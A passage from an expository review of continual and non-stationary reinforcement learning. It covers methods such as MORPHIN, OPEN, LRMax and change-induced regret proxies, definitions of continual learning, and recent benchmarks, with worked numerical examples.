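When "up" appears in M1, for example, its entry starts at 0, while the entry for "left" is 10. The agent's first random try of "up" gives a target value of 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, the agent has to try "up" 23 times before its estimate passes 10. With MORPHIN's formula, using k = 5 and a maximum rate of 0.9, it has to try "up" only twice.

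De la Rosa and colleagues tested MORPHIN on a 9 × 9 grid whose goal moved between opposite corners every 300 episodes. Over 1,500 episodes, MORPHIN found the goal again after every move and took about 23,300 steps in total, compared with 40,700 for ordinary Q-learning. In a separate test, it also learned to use a "jump" action that appeared partway through. However, the ordinary Q-learner is a weak baseline because its exploration faded and never resumed.

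MORPHIN's table kept high values for both corners, which de la Rosa and colleagues present as retained knowledge. These values are useful on a grid where the goal always returns to the old corner. If it never returned, the high values around that corner would be errors the agent had to unlearn.

The third test used a traffic light controller at a two-lane junction. De la Rosa and colleagues raised the rate at which cars arrived, which changes the transitions but not the reward function. MORPHIN detected the change, received more aggressive signal phases as new actions, and recovered quickly. When traffic later became lighter, it did not detect the change, because the new rewards were within the range it had already encountered.

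### New sensors and new states

A change in what the agent observes can leave the underlying problem unchanged. Suppose a robot navigates by coordinates and a software update rotates its map by 90 degrees. The places and the effects of each action are the same, so the best possible return is too, but the robot's old policy now sends it the wrong way. If the robot can work out the rotation, it can correct its coordinates and keep the policy.

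*Learning to Undo* (2026) includes several such changes in its test environments. Simulated robots switch to a rotated frame of reference or from ordinary to polar coordinates. A walking robot starts receiving ten times as many sensor readings, which it can combine to recover the original ones. In the largest change, an agent that learned to balance a pole on a cart from exact measurements has to do so from images alone.

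*Reward as Observation* (2026) trains a policy that sees only rewards, the one signal that such changes do not affect. The policy can therefore run unchanged when the observations are completely different. For example, a policy that tries left once and then keeps to the action that gives reward would work whatever the agent's camera showed. In the new environment, the reward-based policy teaches a second policy, which sees the new observations and learns to imitate it much faster than it could learn from scratch. The researchers transferred policies from two-dimensional to three-dimensional graphics and to a simulated mobile robot in realistic reconstructions of buildings.

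A single number per step carries little information, so the teacher can do well only in tasks where the reward reflects how well the agent is doing. If the agent received no reward until it reached a distant goal, the teacher would have no useful information along the way.

New states can also appear, as when a building gains a room. Papadimitriou and Peng note that adding a state amounts to adding a series of actions, those that lead into it and those available there. By their result, updating the solution takes little computation, but the agent still has to find out what the new room contains.

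Each of these methods deals with some kinds of change and holds the rest fixed.

| Work | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Boutilier and colleagues | Which actions on a fixed list are available | States, rewards, effects of actions |
| Chandak and colleagues | Actions are added | States, rewards, effects of actions |
| Pan and colleagues | Actions are added or removed | States, rewards, effects of actions |
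| De la Rosa and colleagues | Actions are added; rewards or transitions change | States |
| *Reward as Observation* | Observations | Underlying states, actions, rewards, transitions |

Combining these methods would not be straightforward. LAICA and AACL recognise an action by how it changes the state, so a new camera would invalidate both the policy and the map from features to actions. A teacher that relies on rewards would mislead its student if the rewards changed at the same time as the camera.

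## What counts as continual learning, 2020 to 2026

Researchers often use "lifelong", "continual" and "non-stationary" reinforcement learning interchangeably for work on jumps between environments, drifting parameters or new actions. However, Pan, Yang and colleagues observe in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that most work labelled "lifelong" stresses quick adaptation to new tasks, while most work labelled "continual" stresses not forgetting old ones. In multi-task learning, by contrast, the agent trains on a fixed and known set of tasks together. Researchers have tried to sort out these terms by starting from the environment, the behaviour of the best agents, or the test the agent has to pass.

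### Form, scope and driver

Khetarpal and colleagues start from the environment. In their most general problem, every component can depend on time:

M_CRL = (S(t), A(t), r(t), p(t), x(t), O(t))

Here r gives the rewards, p gives the transitions, O is the set of observations, and x is the rule that turns states into observations. This is M_L(t) with observations added and the discount factor left out.

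No agent can learn in an environment that changes arbitrarily, so researchers restrict how it can change. Khetarpal and colleagues list Lipschitz drift, variation budgets and piecewise change, in which a component equals f₀ until time t₀, f₁ from t₀ to t₁, and so on. When an agent acts in discrete steps, this piecewise definition allows any change, because each piece could last a single step. It restricts change only if the number of jumps is limited or each piece has a minimum length.

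The scope of the change is the set of components that vary. The driver is its cause, and it has four possible values:

- Stationary: there is no driver, and the expected value of every component is the same at all times.
- Passive: components change, but the agent's actions have no influence on how.
- Active: the agent's actions influence the change.
- Hybrid: some changes depend on the agent's actions and others don't. A robot's motors corrode with age and also wear out faster if the robot works them hard.

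"Stationary" is a confusing name for a driver, because a stationary driver can still change which static MDP is in force. If a hidden coin toss selects M1 or M2 before every step, the expected reward for left is always 0.5, so the driver is "stationary". It is also stationary if a fair coin picks only the starting mode, and the mode then switches with probability 0.05 after each step. Over 10 steps, no agent can expect more than 5 with the first driver, but an agent that follows its latest reward can expect about 9 with the second. Whether a driver is stationary therefore doesn't determine how well an agent can do.

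The table shows where Khetarpal and colleagues place six existing models.

| Model | Scope | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-task MDP: a set of tasks with fixed probabilities | Any component | None |
| Hidden-parameter MDP: unseen numbers, constant within a task, alter its rules | Transitions, rewards | None |
| Hidden-mode MDP | Transitions, rewards | None or passive |
| Dynamic-parameter MDP, the model behind LILAC | Transitions, rewards | None or passive |
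| Mixed-observability MDP: the agent sees one part of the state | Transitions, rewards | Any |
| Active Markov game: other agents learn at the same time | Transitions, rewards | Any |

A hidden-mode MDP can fall into either class. If it always starts in M1, the expected reward for the action left falls from 1 towards 0.5, which is a passive change. In the first four models, the agent cannot influence which static MDP comes next.

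### When the agent causes the change

When a recommender system shifts its users' tastes, its next static MDP depends on its own actions. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* writes this dependence as

T(m, h, m′) = Pr(Mᵢ₊₁ = m′ | Mᵢ = m, Hᵢ = h)

where Mᵢ is the environment in episode i and Hᵢ is the record of what happened in that episode, including the agent's actions. If the change is passive, h makes no difference, and we can imagine the whole sequence of environments as settled before the agent starts. If the change is active, there is no sequence until somebody names the policy.

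The paper's example is a robot that does one job a day. It earns 8 by walking and 10 by running, but running wears out the motors and lowers later earnings from both. Suppose each day of running reduces all later earnings by 5%. Over 30 days, a robot that always runs earns 157 and one that always walks earns 240. The best plan is to walk for 25 days and run for the last five, which earns 245.

No fixed list of static MDPs can show this. On any given day, whatever the state of the motors, running earns a quarter more than walking, so running wins on both the list of environments that a running robot produces and the list that a walking robot produces. Dynamic regret is misleading in the same way. The runner has zero dynamic regret because it always picks the best action for the current environment. The walker gives up 2 a day, for a regret of 60, but its total reward is 83 higher than the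 runner's.

The robot's wear, like other hidden causes of change, can become part of the state of one large partially observable MDP, in which the robot's whole life is a single episode. According to the paper, methods for such long episodes usually assume that the agent can return to every state. A public health service can't return to every state, because the treatments of past decades affect its patients' condition today.

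The paper instead assumes that the environment changes in a fixed way, so that a policy's performance in the next episode depends only on its performance in this one and on what the agent does meanwhile. Its method, OPEN, forecasts a policy's performance from past records. Like Prognosticator, OPEN uses importance sampling to estimate how the policy would have performed in each past episode. It then uses importance sampling again to estimate how the environment would have changed if that policy had chosen the actions.

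Suppose the robot has chosen between walking and running by coin toss, and we want to forecast its reward if it always runs. With fresh motors, running earns 10 today. Tomorrow it will earn 9.5 if the robot ran today and 10 if it walked, so the raw records average 9.75, which includes only half the drop caused by wear. OPEN gives a weight of 2 to days when the robot ran and 0 to days when it walked, which corrects the average to 9.5.

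OPEN fits a line that predicts each episode's performance from the one before. Importance sampling makes these inputs very noisy, and noise in the inputs flattens a fitted line. If the noise is as large as the signal, the slope is half its true value no matter how much data there is. OPEN therefore first predicts each estimate from the preceding one, which filters out much of the noise.

The researchers tested OPEN on the robot, the diabetes simulator, a car whose engine weakens more the faster the agent drives it, and air ambulances that wear out with use while the number of emergencies rises and falls. OPEN generally predicted future performance better than a version of Prognosticator, even for diabetes, where the changes were passive. When change was fast, OPEN's forecasts sometimes varied so much that the total error was high.

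The assumption that present performance is enough to predict the next episode fails for damage that doesn't yet affect performance. For example, a motor that works normally until it breaks gives the same return whether it has a year left or an hour. OPEN also only evaluates proposed policies, leaving the search for good ones to later work.

### Agents that never stop learning

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) informally call a problem continual if the best agents never stop learning. Formally, they define an agent λ as any function from histories to probabilities of actions. An environment e is any function from a history and an action to probabilities of observations, so it need not be an MDP or stay fixed.

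Every learning algorithm searches through some collection of simpler behaviours, such as all the policies that a particular neural network can represent. Abel and colleagues call this collection a basis, B. A learning rule σ selects one member of the basis after each history. The basis generates the agent λ if there is a σ such that

λ(h) = σ(h)(h) for every history h that can occur.

In words, the agent always acts as some member of the basis would, and σ specifies which one.

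The agent "sometimes reaches" the basis if there is a history h that can occur and a member b of the basis such that

λ(hh′) = b(hh′) for every possible continuation h′.

An agent reaches the basis B if, after some history, it stops searching and behaves like a single member of B forever. A continual learning agent, relative to B, is one that B generates but that never reaches B.

A reinforcement learning problem consists of an environment e, a performance measure v and a set Λ of available agents. If B is a subset of Λ that generates all of Λ, then (e, v, Λ, B) is a continual problem when no agent with the highest v ever reaches B.

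For example, suppose the basis contains "always left" and "always right". If a hidden coin toss permanently picks M1 or M2, an optimal agent tries one action, learns which one is rewarded, and sticks with it, so the problem is not continual. If the environment instead switches between M1 and M2 with probability 0.05 after every step, an agent that settles on one action will be wrong half the time in the long run. The best agents keep switching, so the problem is continual.

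Whether a problem counts as continual depends on the basis. Suppose we add a third agent to the basis that repeats its last action if that action was rewarded and otherwise takes the other one. This is the best behaviour in the switching environment, so the best agent is now in the basis and has nothing left to search for. The problem is no longer continual, even though the environment is the same as before. Abel and colleagues prove that, apart from a degenerate case, every continual problem stops being continual under some other basis.

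They argue that this doesn't make the definition empty, because in practice the designer picks a network that fits the available memory and computing time, and this choice determines the basis. They also conjecture that any definition of learning or convergence must depend on some arbitrary reference point. This defence is reasonable, but it means that "continual" describes a problem paired with a limited agent, and the same problem can stop being continual when the agent has more computing power.

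The definition can also seem oddly strict. A single possible history after which the agent stops learning disqualifies it, so an agent that stops with a probability of one in a million is not a continual learner. Abel and colleagues mention looser versions that require the agent to stop with high probability, or to come close to a member of the basis. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a given agent sometimes reaches a given basis.

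Their experiment used ten small grid worlds with different walls and rewards. The world switched with probability 0.001 per step, and the agent couldn't see which one it was in. Over 250 runs, Q-learning with a constant learning rate earned more reward than Q-learning with a learning rate that shrank to zero, a result they call unsurprising.

### Change and endless learning are separate

An environment can change without making a problem continual in Abel's sense. If the reward for left in M1 falls gradually from 1 to 0.5 and the reward for right stays at 0, "always left" is the best policy throughout. If M1 turns into M2 once, after step 5, the best agent changes its behaviour only once. If a coin toss decides between M1 and M2 before every step, all agents do equally well, including those that never learn. Abel and colleagues give a similar example from image recognition, where the mix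 of images can shift by any amount, but the problem is not continual if one fixed classifier labels every image correctly.

Even a fixed environment can require endless learning. Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms, and going left is rewarded in one and going right in the other. This is a static MDP with an obvious best policy. But if the agent is too simple to base its action on the room, its basis (the set of behaviors it can choose from) contains only "always left" and "always right", and the best available agent has to keep switching between them forever.

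Neither definition can replace the other. Khetarpal and colleagues' taxonomy describes what happens to the agent, and two teams can agree on it but disagree about how large the agent should be. Abel and colleagues' definition identifies the cases where a designer can't train a policy and then freeze it. They point out that their environments depend on the whole history and so can include any change over time, which makes their framework just as general, but it also adds a condition on the agents.

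### What the test asks for

Much of the disagreement over names is about how agents are tested rather than about the environment. The survey by Pan and colleagues sorts experiments into four scenarios. Mₖ is the static MDP of task k, and M_K is that of the latest task.

| Scenario | How tasks differ | Test | Agent knows which task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong adaptation | Not specified | Only M_K | Not specified |
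| Non-stationarity learning | Rewards or transitions | All tasks | Yes |
| Task-incremental learning | Rewards and transitions | All tasks | Yes |
| Task-agnostic learning | Not specified | All tasks | No |

Suppose an agent learns in M1 and then in M2, replacing "always left" with "always right". It scores a perfect 10 for lifelong adaptation but averages 5 when tested on both tasks. An agent that kept both policies can average 10 if it is told which task it faces, or 9.5 if it has to find out by trying one action first.

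Formally, non-stationarity learning requires the rewards or the transitions to differ between tasks, and task-incremental learning requires both to differ, so every task-incremental experiment also meets the condition for non-stationarity learning. In practice, the survey separates them by degree. Tasks in non-stationarity learning share an underlying logic, while tasks in task-incremental learning can even have different states and actions. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are not clear-cut.

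Whether an agent should be tested on old tasks depends on whether those tasks will recur. Khetarpal and colleagues give the example of somebody who learned tennis as a child and, without practice, plays badly later in life, which may not be a failure of learning. They also describe a taxi-driving agent that faces the morning rush, lunchtime and the evening rush every day. An agent that improves only its return in the current period will take many learning steps in that period and lose its skill in the others. An agent that maximises its return over its whole future has a reason to keep all three skills, because it will need each again tomorrow. On this view, the value of remembering is the future reward it brings, so the objective determines the right balance between adapting and remembering.

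### A fixed world that is too big for the agent

All these classifications except Abel's treat change as a property of the environment. The alternative, mentioned earlier with hidden modes, is that the world is fixed but the agent can't fully see it. In a stronger version, the agent is also too small to represent the whole world. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), an announcement from a Canadian research institute, summarises a talk in which Javed called this the big world hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the world in many problems is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and the agent can't represent the best policy. Javed and the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton developed the idea in a 2024 paper.

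Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that the usual foundations of the field are wrong for continual learning. They reject four of them:

- MDPs, together with the assumptions that usually come with them, such as that the agent can revisit every state. They remark that their reader can never return to the state before reading their words.
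- The aim of producing a fixed object, such as an optimal policy. An agent too small to store the value of every state has to keep deciding what to retain.
- The expected sum of rewards as the measure of success. Estimating it requires starting again from the same point, and in a world without resets a high average may only show that the agent was lucky in where it ended up.
- Benchmarks divided into episodes, since these restore the conditions under which continual learning is unnecessary.

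In place of MDPs, they use the same general histories as Abel and colleagues. In place of expected reward, they propose deviation regret:

ρ = (1/T) · Σₜ ( E[Gₜ | Hₜ₋₁, φ(σ)] − E[Gₜ | Hₜ₋₁, σ] )

Here σ is the agent's learning rule, Hₜ₋₁ is its history before step t, and Gₜ is the return from step t over some horizon. The deviation φ is a systematic change to the agent's behaviour, for example "always follow policy π instead". The formula measures how much better the agent would have done from each point it actually reached by making that change.

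In their example, an agent gets a reward of 2 per step for staying in a good room, 1 per step for staying in a poor room, and −10 for moving between them. With a discount factor of 0.5, an agent that has moved into the poor room gets a return of 2 by staying and −10 + 0.5 × 4 = −8 by going back. Staying therefore has no deviation regret, even though an agent that had never left the good room would have a return of 4. Elelimy and colleagues think it pointless to blame the agent for a past move. With a discount factor above 11/12, going back would give the higher return, and an agent that stayed would have positive deviation regret.

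The walking and running robot exposes a weakness in this measure. With a discount factor of 0.9 and fresh motors, always running returns 69 and always walking returns 80, so a runner starts with a deviation regret of 11. After 60 days of running, rewards are less than 5% of what they were, and the regret has shrunk to about 0.5. Averaged over a long life, it tends to zero. By this standard, the runner ends up well adapted to an environment it has ruined. Elelimy and colleagues suggest slowly lengthening the horizon to push agents out of dead ends, but this doesn't help once the motors have worn out.

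Elelimy and colleagues concede that their measure, deviation regret, can't rank agents. Suppose an agent's first move leads either to endless rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always plays rock, or to endless games of Go against a strong opponent. An agent that happens to pick rock-paper-scissors will earn more than a much better learner that picks Go. Elelimy and colleagues reasonably doubt that an uninformed first move should decide which agent ranks higher, but deviation regret provides no other way to compare them. The researchers accept that leaderboards may still need expected returns.

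One experiment removed the resets from a simulated swimming robot and trained it with PPO for 50 million steps. All ten runs learned for a while and then collapsed, and none was still learning after 20 million steps. Saved copies of each agent's network from earlier in training would have done better from the same points, so the agents could represent a good policy but failed to keep it. Deviation regret reveals this failure, which a falling reward curve alone would not. But the swimmer's physics never changed, so the failure occurred in a static MDP, and the experiment is better evidence against training with resets than against MDPs.

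Other work in this line tries to build the big world itself. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes that in a test environment, making an agent larger should never bring diminishing returns, and the best agent of any finite size should never stop learning. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), the agent is a program running inside the same computer as its environment, so it is always smaller than its world, however much capacity it has. This setup is provably equivalent to an agent interacting with a partially observable MDP with infinitely many states.

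### What static MDPs are still good for

That equivalence suggests a reply to the objection. Even an agent embedded in its world faces a problem that we can write as a fixed decision process. Gazi and colleagues point out that taking the whole history as the state always gives an MDP. An agent can't learn by revisiting the states of this MDP because they never repeat, but that problem comes from assuming that states recur, which the MDP notation doesn't require.

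Recurrence doesn't make continual learning unnecessary either. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) shows that an agent can be a continual learner in Abel's sense under assumptions close to ergodicity, which make its long-run experience independent of where it started. Random switching between M1 and M2 is a simple example. Both modes keep returning forever, and the best agents never settle on either of the two fixed policies.

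Deviation regret itself relies on a sequence of environments. Elelimy and colleagues describe the agent as passing through a series of "worlds", one for each history, and compare returns within each world. These returns are conditioned on the history instead of a named static MDP, much as in Ring's 2005 definition.

Static MDPs are practical because researchers can specify a change precisely and repeat it. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) quotes Abel's definition but uses a sequence of static MDPs "for simplicity". One of its tests gives Half-Cheetah, the running robot from the LILAC experiments, a speed limit. Every million steps, the robot loses its back or front leg, or gets the missing one back. Over eight stages, it is intact in four, missing its back leg in two and missing its front leg in two.

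They require that the agent not forget, which they express as

V_π^(κ)(s) ≥ V_{π*κ}^(κ)(s) − ε

for every state s and every earlier environment κ. The current policy π, run in environment κ, must come within ε of the best policy π*κ that the agent found when κ was in force. Both sides are conditional returns, so the test depends on naming κ. With it, the researchers could show that existing methods generally failed to keep both the old skills and the speed limit, and that penalties on changing important network weights helped only in part.

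Coursey and colleagues can give every algorithm the same eight stages because they decide when the robot loses its legs. If the robot could break its own legs by running too fast, cautious and reckless algorithms would face different environments, and their scores would not be comparable.

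## How much a change costs an old policy, 2021 to 2026

When researchers control the changes, as Coursey and colleagues do, they can measure how much each one reduces the old policy's performance by running that policy in the new environment. Predicting this loss from the change itself would be more useful, because an agent could use the prediction to choose whether to keep its policy, go back to an older one or start learning again.

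### Close environments have close optimal values

Lecarpentier, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, a paper published in its final form in 2021, proved that similar static MDPs have similar optimal values. This is a Lipschitz condition like those on drift and on similar actions, but it applies across environments. For each state and action, they measure the difference between a new environment and an old one, whose components carry a bar:

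D(s, a) = |R(s, a) − R̄(s, a)| + γ · Σₛ′ V̄*(s′) · |P(s′ | s, a) − P̄(s′ | s, a)|

V̄* is the best achievable value in the old environment, so a change in where an action leads counts for more if the states involved are valuable. The differences then add up over future steps:

d(s, a) = D(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · max over a′ of d(s′, a′)

The optimal value of an action can't differ between the two environments by more than d.

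Suppose an old environment has one state, where going left gives a reward of 0.3 and going right gives 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.9, their optimal values are 3 and 2.8. The agent knows that no reward in the new environment differs from the old one by more than 0.01, so d is 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, and the new optimal values are at most 3.1 for left and 2.9 for right. The agent tries left, finds that the reward is still 0.3, and concludes that going left forever has a value of 3. Since the value of right is at most 2.9, the agent never needs to try it.

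RMax, a standard algorithm that doesn't transfer anything, assumes that every unfamiliar action has the highest possible value, here 10, so it has to try both. Lipschitz RMax (LRMax) is the same algorithm with the lower ceilings on those values. With high probability, the ceilings are never below the true values, so they don't make LRMax rule out a better action. In the worst case, LRMax learns as slowly as an agent that starts from scratch.

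This safety depends on the limit of 0.01 being correct. If the reward for going right is now 1, an agent that trusts the limit will keep getting 3 instead of 10. Without a limit, LRMax has to assume the largest possible difference for any action it hasn't tried often enough. With a discount factor of 0.9, D can be as large as 19, which is useless as an upper bound when no return exceeds 10. Lecarpentier and colleagues suggest estimating the limit from the environments the agent has already met. If there are five equally likely environments, their formula requires the agent to sample environments 17 times to be 95% confident in the estimate.

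The test of LRMax used an 11 × 11 grid with three goal cells in one corner. The environments differed in the rewards at the goals, between 0.8 and 1, and in the chance of slipping, between 0 and 0.1. The agents faced 15 successive tasks drawn from a set of five. LRMax benefited from transfer by the second task. MaxQInit, which uses the highest values from earlier tasks as an upper bound, did not benefit until the twelfth. Its guarantee and its test both require a finite set of tasks. LRMax never did worse than RMax, but the tasks were so similar that there was a lot to transfer. LRMax requires all environments to have the same states and actions.

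Later work tries to measure the distance between environments in harder cases. *Lipschitz Lifelong Monte Carlo Tree Search for Mastering Non-Stationary Tasks* (2025) trains a neural network to model each environment and uses the distance between the two networks' parameters to compute an upper bound on the distance between the environments. This works with continuous states, but a large parameter distance may not mean that anything has changed, because two networks can make identical predictions with very different parameters, for example if their hidden units are in a different order. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, compare individual states across two environments and prove tighter bounds on the loss from transferring a policy.

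Close optimal values do not guarantee that the old policy is still good. Consider two one-state environments:

| | Left | Right | Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| M4 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

The best return is 10 in both M3 and M4. But "always left", the best policy of M3, earns only 8 in M4, and "always up", the best policy of M4, earns only 5 in M3. To bound the old policy's loss, we need to know how much its own return can change as well as how much the best return can change. Lecarpentier and colleagues prove a similar result for the value of a fixed policy, and adding the two bounds gives an upper bound on the loss.

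### Loss as a share of what is possible

Birkbeck and colleagues measure the loss itself. Their scaled optimal policy regret, for a change from environment i to environment j, is

SOPR(i, j) = (best return in j − return of i's best policy in j) / (best return in j − worst return in j)

Scaled regret is 0 if the old policy is still the best and 1 if it has become the worst. For M3 and M4 the worst return is 0, from always going right. The change from M3 to M4 therefore has a scaled regret of (10 − 8)/10 = 0.2, and the change from M4 to M3 has a scaled regret of (10 − 5)/10 = 0.5. A symmetric distance gives the same number in both directions, so it can't match both values. The closest single value is 0.35, which is off by 0.15 in each direction.

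The scaling separates losses the agent could avoid from losses it couldn't. If every reward in M3 halves, the return of "always left" falls from 10 to 5, but no policy earns more, so the scaled regret is 0. Birkbeck and colleagues give the example of a new wall that blocks a valuable goal. Comparing returns before and after the change would count the loss caused by the wall against the policy.

Scaling also exaggerates the loss when all policies earn nearly the same. Suppose left gives a reward of 0.51 and right gives 0.49, and the two rewards are then swapped. The old policy earns 4.9 instead of 5.1, a loss of 4%, but its scaled regret is 1 because no policy earns less. The change from M1 to M2, in which the old policy loses all its reward, also has a scaled regret of 1. If all policies earn exactly the same, scaled regret is undefined (0/0).

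The paper's printed formula sums this ratio over all optimal policies of the old environment, but the paper states that the result lies between 0 and 1. Those bounds hold for a single policy or an average over policies, but not for a sum. For example, if left and right both give a reward of 1 in the old environment and only up gives any reward in the new one, the two old policies each have a ratio of 1, so their sum is 2. Every random mixture of left and right is also optimal in the old environment, so the full sum has no upper limit.

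The ratio is undefined whenever the old policy can't run in the new environment, for example because an action has disappeared. It also takes a lot of computation, since the researcher first has to find the best and worst policies of the new environment, and by then the agent no longer needs a prediction.

### A cheap substitute

Birkbeck and colleagues therefore look for a quantity that is easy to compute and rises and falls with the scaled regret. They call any such quantity a change-induced regret proxy, or CHIRP. Their example is the 1-Wasserstein distance between an action's outcomes (the next state and reward) in the two environments.

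The formula compares outcomes of the same action in the same state. If we pooled the outcomes of both actions, M1 and M2 would look identical, because each has one action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0.

For M3 and M4 the distances are 0.2 for left, 0 for right and 0.5 for up, an average of 0.23 in either direction. The distance can be badly wrong in both directions because it ignores which changes affect the choice of action:

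- If the reward for right in M1 rises from 0 to 0.9, the average distance is 0.45, but "always left" is still the best policy and loses nothing.
- If 0.51 and 0.49 trade places, the average distance is 0.02, but the scaled regret is 1.

The distance's usefulness therefore depends on how common such cases are, which only experiments can settle. Birkbeck and colleagues first used a 20 × 20 grid in which an agent walks to a goal. They created 10,500 variations by moving the start and the goal, and calculated both quantities for each. The correlation was 0.875, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. This is strong, but the test covered a narrow kind of change, since the agent's moves had the same effects in every variation.

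Computing the exact distance on this grid takes 1,296 combinations of state and action, but a random sample of 15 gave nearly the same answer, with an average error of −0.0025. Another method, intended for more complex tasks, draws a range of rewards and then searches for states and actions that produce them, so that the sample covers both good and bad situations. It was less accurate than random sampling on the grid, but its estimates varied 14% less on simulated robot tasks.

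Those robot tasks come from Meta-World, a set of simulations in which a robot arm performs tasks such as pressing a handle or unlocking a door. Birkbeck and colleagues trained 20 agents on each of ten tasks, then added growing errors to the agents' observations and actions to imitate worn sensors and motors. The correlation between distance and scaled regret fell to 0.60. A straight line fitted to the distances would explain 36% of the variation in regret, compared with 77% on the grid. One reason is that the robots usually either succeeded or failed, with few results in between.

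Robots also lost all their performance at much smaller distances than the agents on the grid, so the same distance can mean different losses in different settings. Birkbeck and colleagues fit a curve for each setting to predict loss from distance, which would allow comparisons between benchmarks. But fitting the curve requires measured losses, which in Meta-World came from the 200 trained agents, so the curve saves work only if many more changes of the same kind will follow.

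### Deciding which policy to reuse

An agent with several stored policies can use such distances to decide which one to run. Birkbeck and colleagues build on Lifetime Policy Reuse, a method that Bossens and Sobey (2021) developed in *Lifetime policy reuse and the importance of task capacity*. Earlier systems tended to add policies as new tasks arrived, so their memory use kept growing. Lifetime Policy Reuse instead keeps a fixed number of policies, continues to train them as they are used, and learns by trial and error which one earns the most reward on each task. Bossens and Sobey decide how many policies to store based on "task capacity", the number of tasks that one policy can handle. They tested the method on 18 versions of Pacman and up to 125 versions of balancing a pole on a cart.

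Birkbeck and colleagues replaced the trial and error with a calculation. They estimated the distance between each of the 45 pairs of their ten robot tasks, which took about ten seconds per pair, then grouped tasks that were close to each other and used one policy for each group. The rest of the method is the same, so comparing the two versions shows what the calculated grouping adds.

In the first of the two experiments described earlier, the agents practised each task for 700,000 steps, and the score was the sum of their success rates on all ten tasks over the whole run. The calculated grouping scored 912, Lifetime Policy Reuse 697 and soft actor-critic 252. In the second, where the task changed at random, the calculated grouping came first with 79.7%. Lifetime Policy Reuse reached 64.7%, just behind soft actor-critic.

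Part of the difference arises because trial and error can leave a policy undertrained. In one run with six policies, Lifetime Policy Reuse never assigned one of them to any task. That policy was trained only when the selector picked it at random, so it fell further behind and became even less likely to be chosen. A fixed grouping avoids this from the first step.

The grouping also had errors, such as putting the task "push back" with two plate-sliding tasks. Their shared policy succeeded at "push back" 0.7% of the time, compared with 7.3% for soft actor-critic. The task gives almost no reward until the robot solves it, so a policy with more varied practice was more likely to find a solution by chance.

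The results support choosing a sensible grouping of tasks early and keeping it fixed. They are weaker evidence for the distance itself, because no agent in the experiments used a fixed grouping chosen another way. Somebody reading the list of tasks would probably put "press handle" with "press handle side" and "reach" with "reach with wall", and that might have worked equally well. The 0.60 correlation doesn't settle whether the distance is a good basis for grouping either, because it comes from worn sensors and motors within each task, while the grouping relies on distances between different tasks.

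Three features of the experiments would also be hard to reproduce outside a simulator:

- To sample outcomes, Birkbeck and colleagues changed the simulator so that they could place the robot in any state. They suggest using the agent's own experience when this is impossible, but then the estimate covers only the situations the agent has visited.
- They computed all the distances before the agent started, which requires access to every future task.
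- The two competing methods designed for lifelong learning had about a fourteenth of the training steps used in earlier work on one of them. The limit was the same for every method, but it hurts most those that need a lot of practice before they can reuse anything.

### What a score counts

An agent can score perfectly on its current environment but much worse on all its environments together, as the earlier comparison of test scenarios showed. Researchers also measure forgetting, the drop in return on an earlier task, and forward transfer, the benefit of earlier learning on a new task. Suppose an agent learns "always left" in M3, then moves to M4, learns "always up" and keeps nothing else. Its return on M3 drops by 5, so its forgetting is 5. Its forward transfer is positive because the policy it learned in M3 has a return of 8 in M4, while an agent acting at random would have started at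 6.

For an agent that keeps only its latest policy, forgetting is the scaled regret when the environment changes back. If the environment changed back from M4 to M3, the agent would lose 5 out of a possible 10, or 0.5. A small loss when the environment changes therefore doesn't imply a small loss when it changes back.

The 2025 survey of continual reinforcement learning by Pan and colleagues found that several benchmarks report average performance on all tasks, forgetting and forward transfer. These include Continual World, a sequence of Meta-World tasks, and COOM, which uses 3D video-game scenes. The survey concludes that no single benchmark is ideal because each tests something different. To measure any of the three quantities, the evaluator must put the agent back into an old environment or compare it with an agent that has no history, which is easy in a simulator.

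*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) proposes a test in which the agent has one life in a world with several regions. Nothing resets, so any beans the agent eats are gone for good. Crossing into a new region changes only the colours the agent sees, and it isn't told that it has crossed. The paper doesn't specify how long the test should last. The test would be closer to a real deployment, but it can't directly measure how much worse the old policy performs because of a change, since researchers can't run the old and new policies from the same moment.

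### What recent benchmarks change

*NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a toolkit that adds changes to standard simulated tasks. The user chooses when and how a parameter changes. For example, the mass of a pole can grow by 0.1 at every step while gravity moves randomly up or down every third step. The user also decides whether the agent receives nothing, a signal that something has changed, the size of the change, or a model of the current environment. The agent never receives information about future changes.

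NS-Gym can compute the old policy's regret when the best new policy is known. Because it usually isn't, the toolkit also offers the average difference between a set of policies' returns before and after the change. This is easier to compute but can mislead. If every reward halves, the average return drops by half even though the agent has nothing to learn. If a new action gives twice the reward of the old ones, the average return doesn't drop, even though the agent should learn to use that action. Another measure is the largest change in any transition probability. It needs no policy, but it doesn't account for rewards or for whether the agent ever visits the affected states.

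Some of the benchmark results give a rough check on how predictably loss follows from change. One of the six algorithms tested, a deep Q-learning agent, trained in the original environment and then ran in a changed one without being told of the change. In the frozen lake environment, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 for falling through a hole. In the other environment, a grid with a narrow bridge, a fall gives a reward of -1. Keplinger and colleagues changed the probability that a move works as intended in both. The estimates of scaled regret below use the best of the tested algorithms in place of the best policy.

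| Chance that a move works | Lake: old policy | Lake: best algorithm | Lake: scaled regret | Bridge: old policy | Bridge: best algorithm | Bridge: scaled regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.06 | −0.72 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
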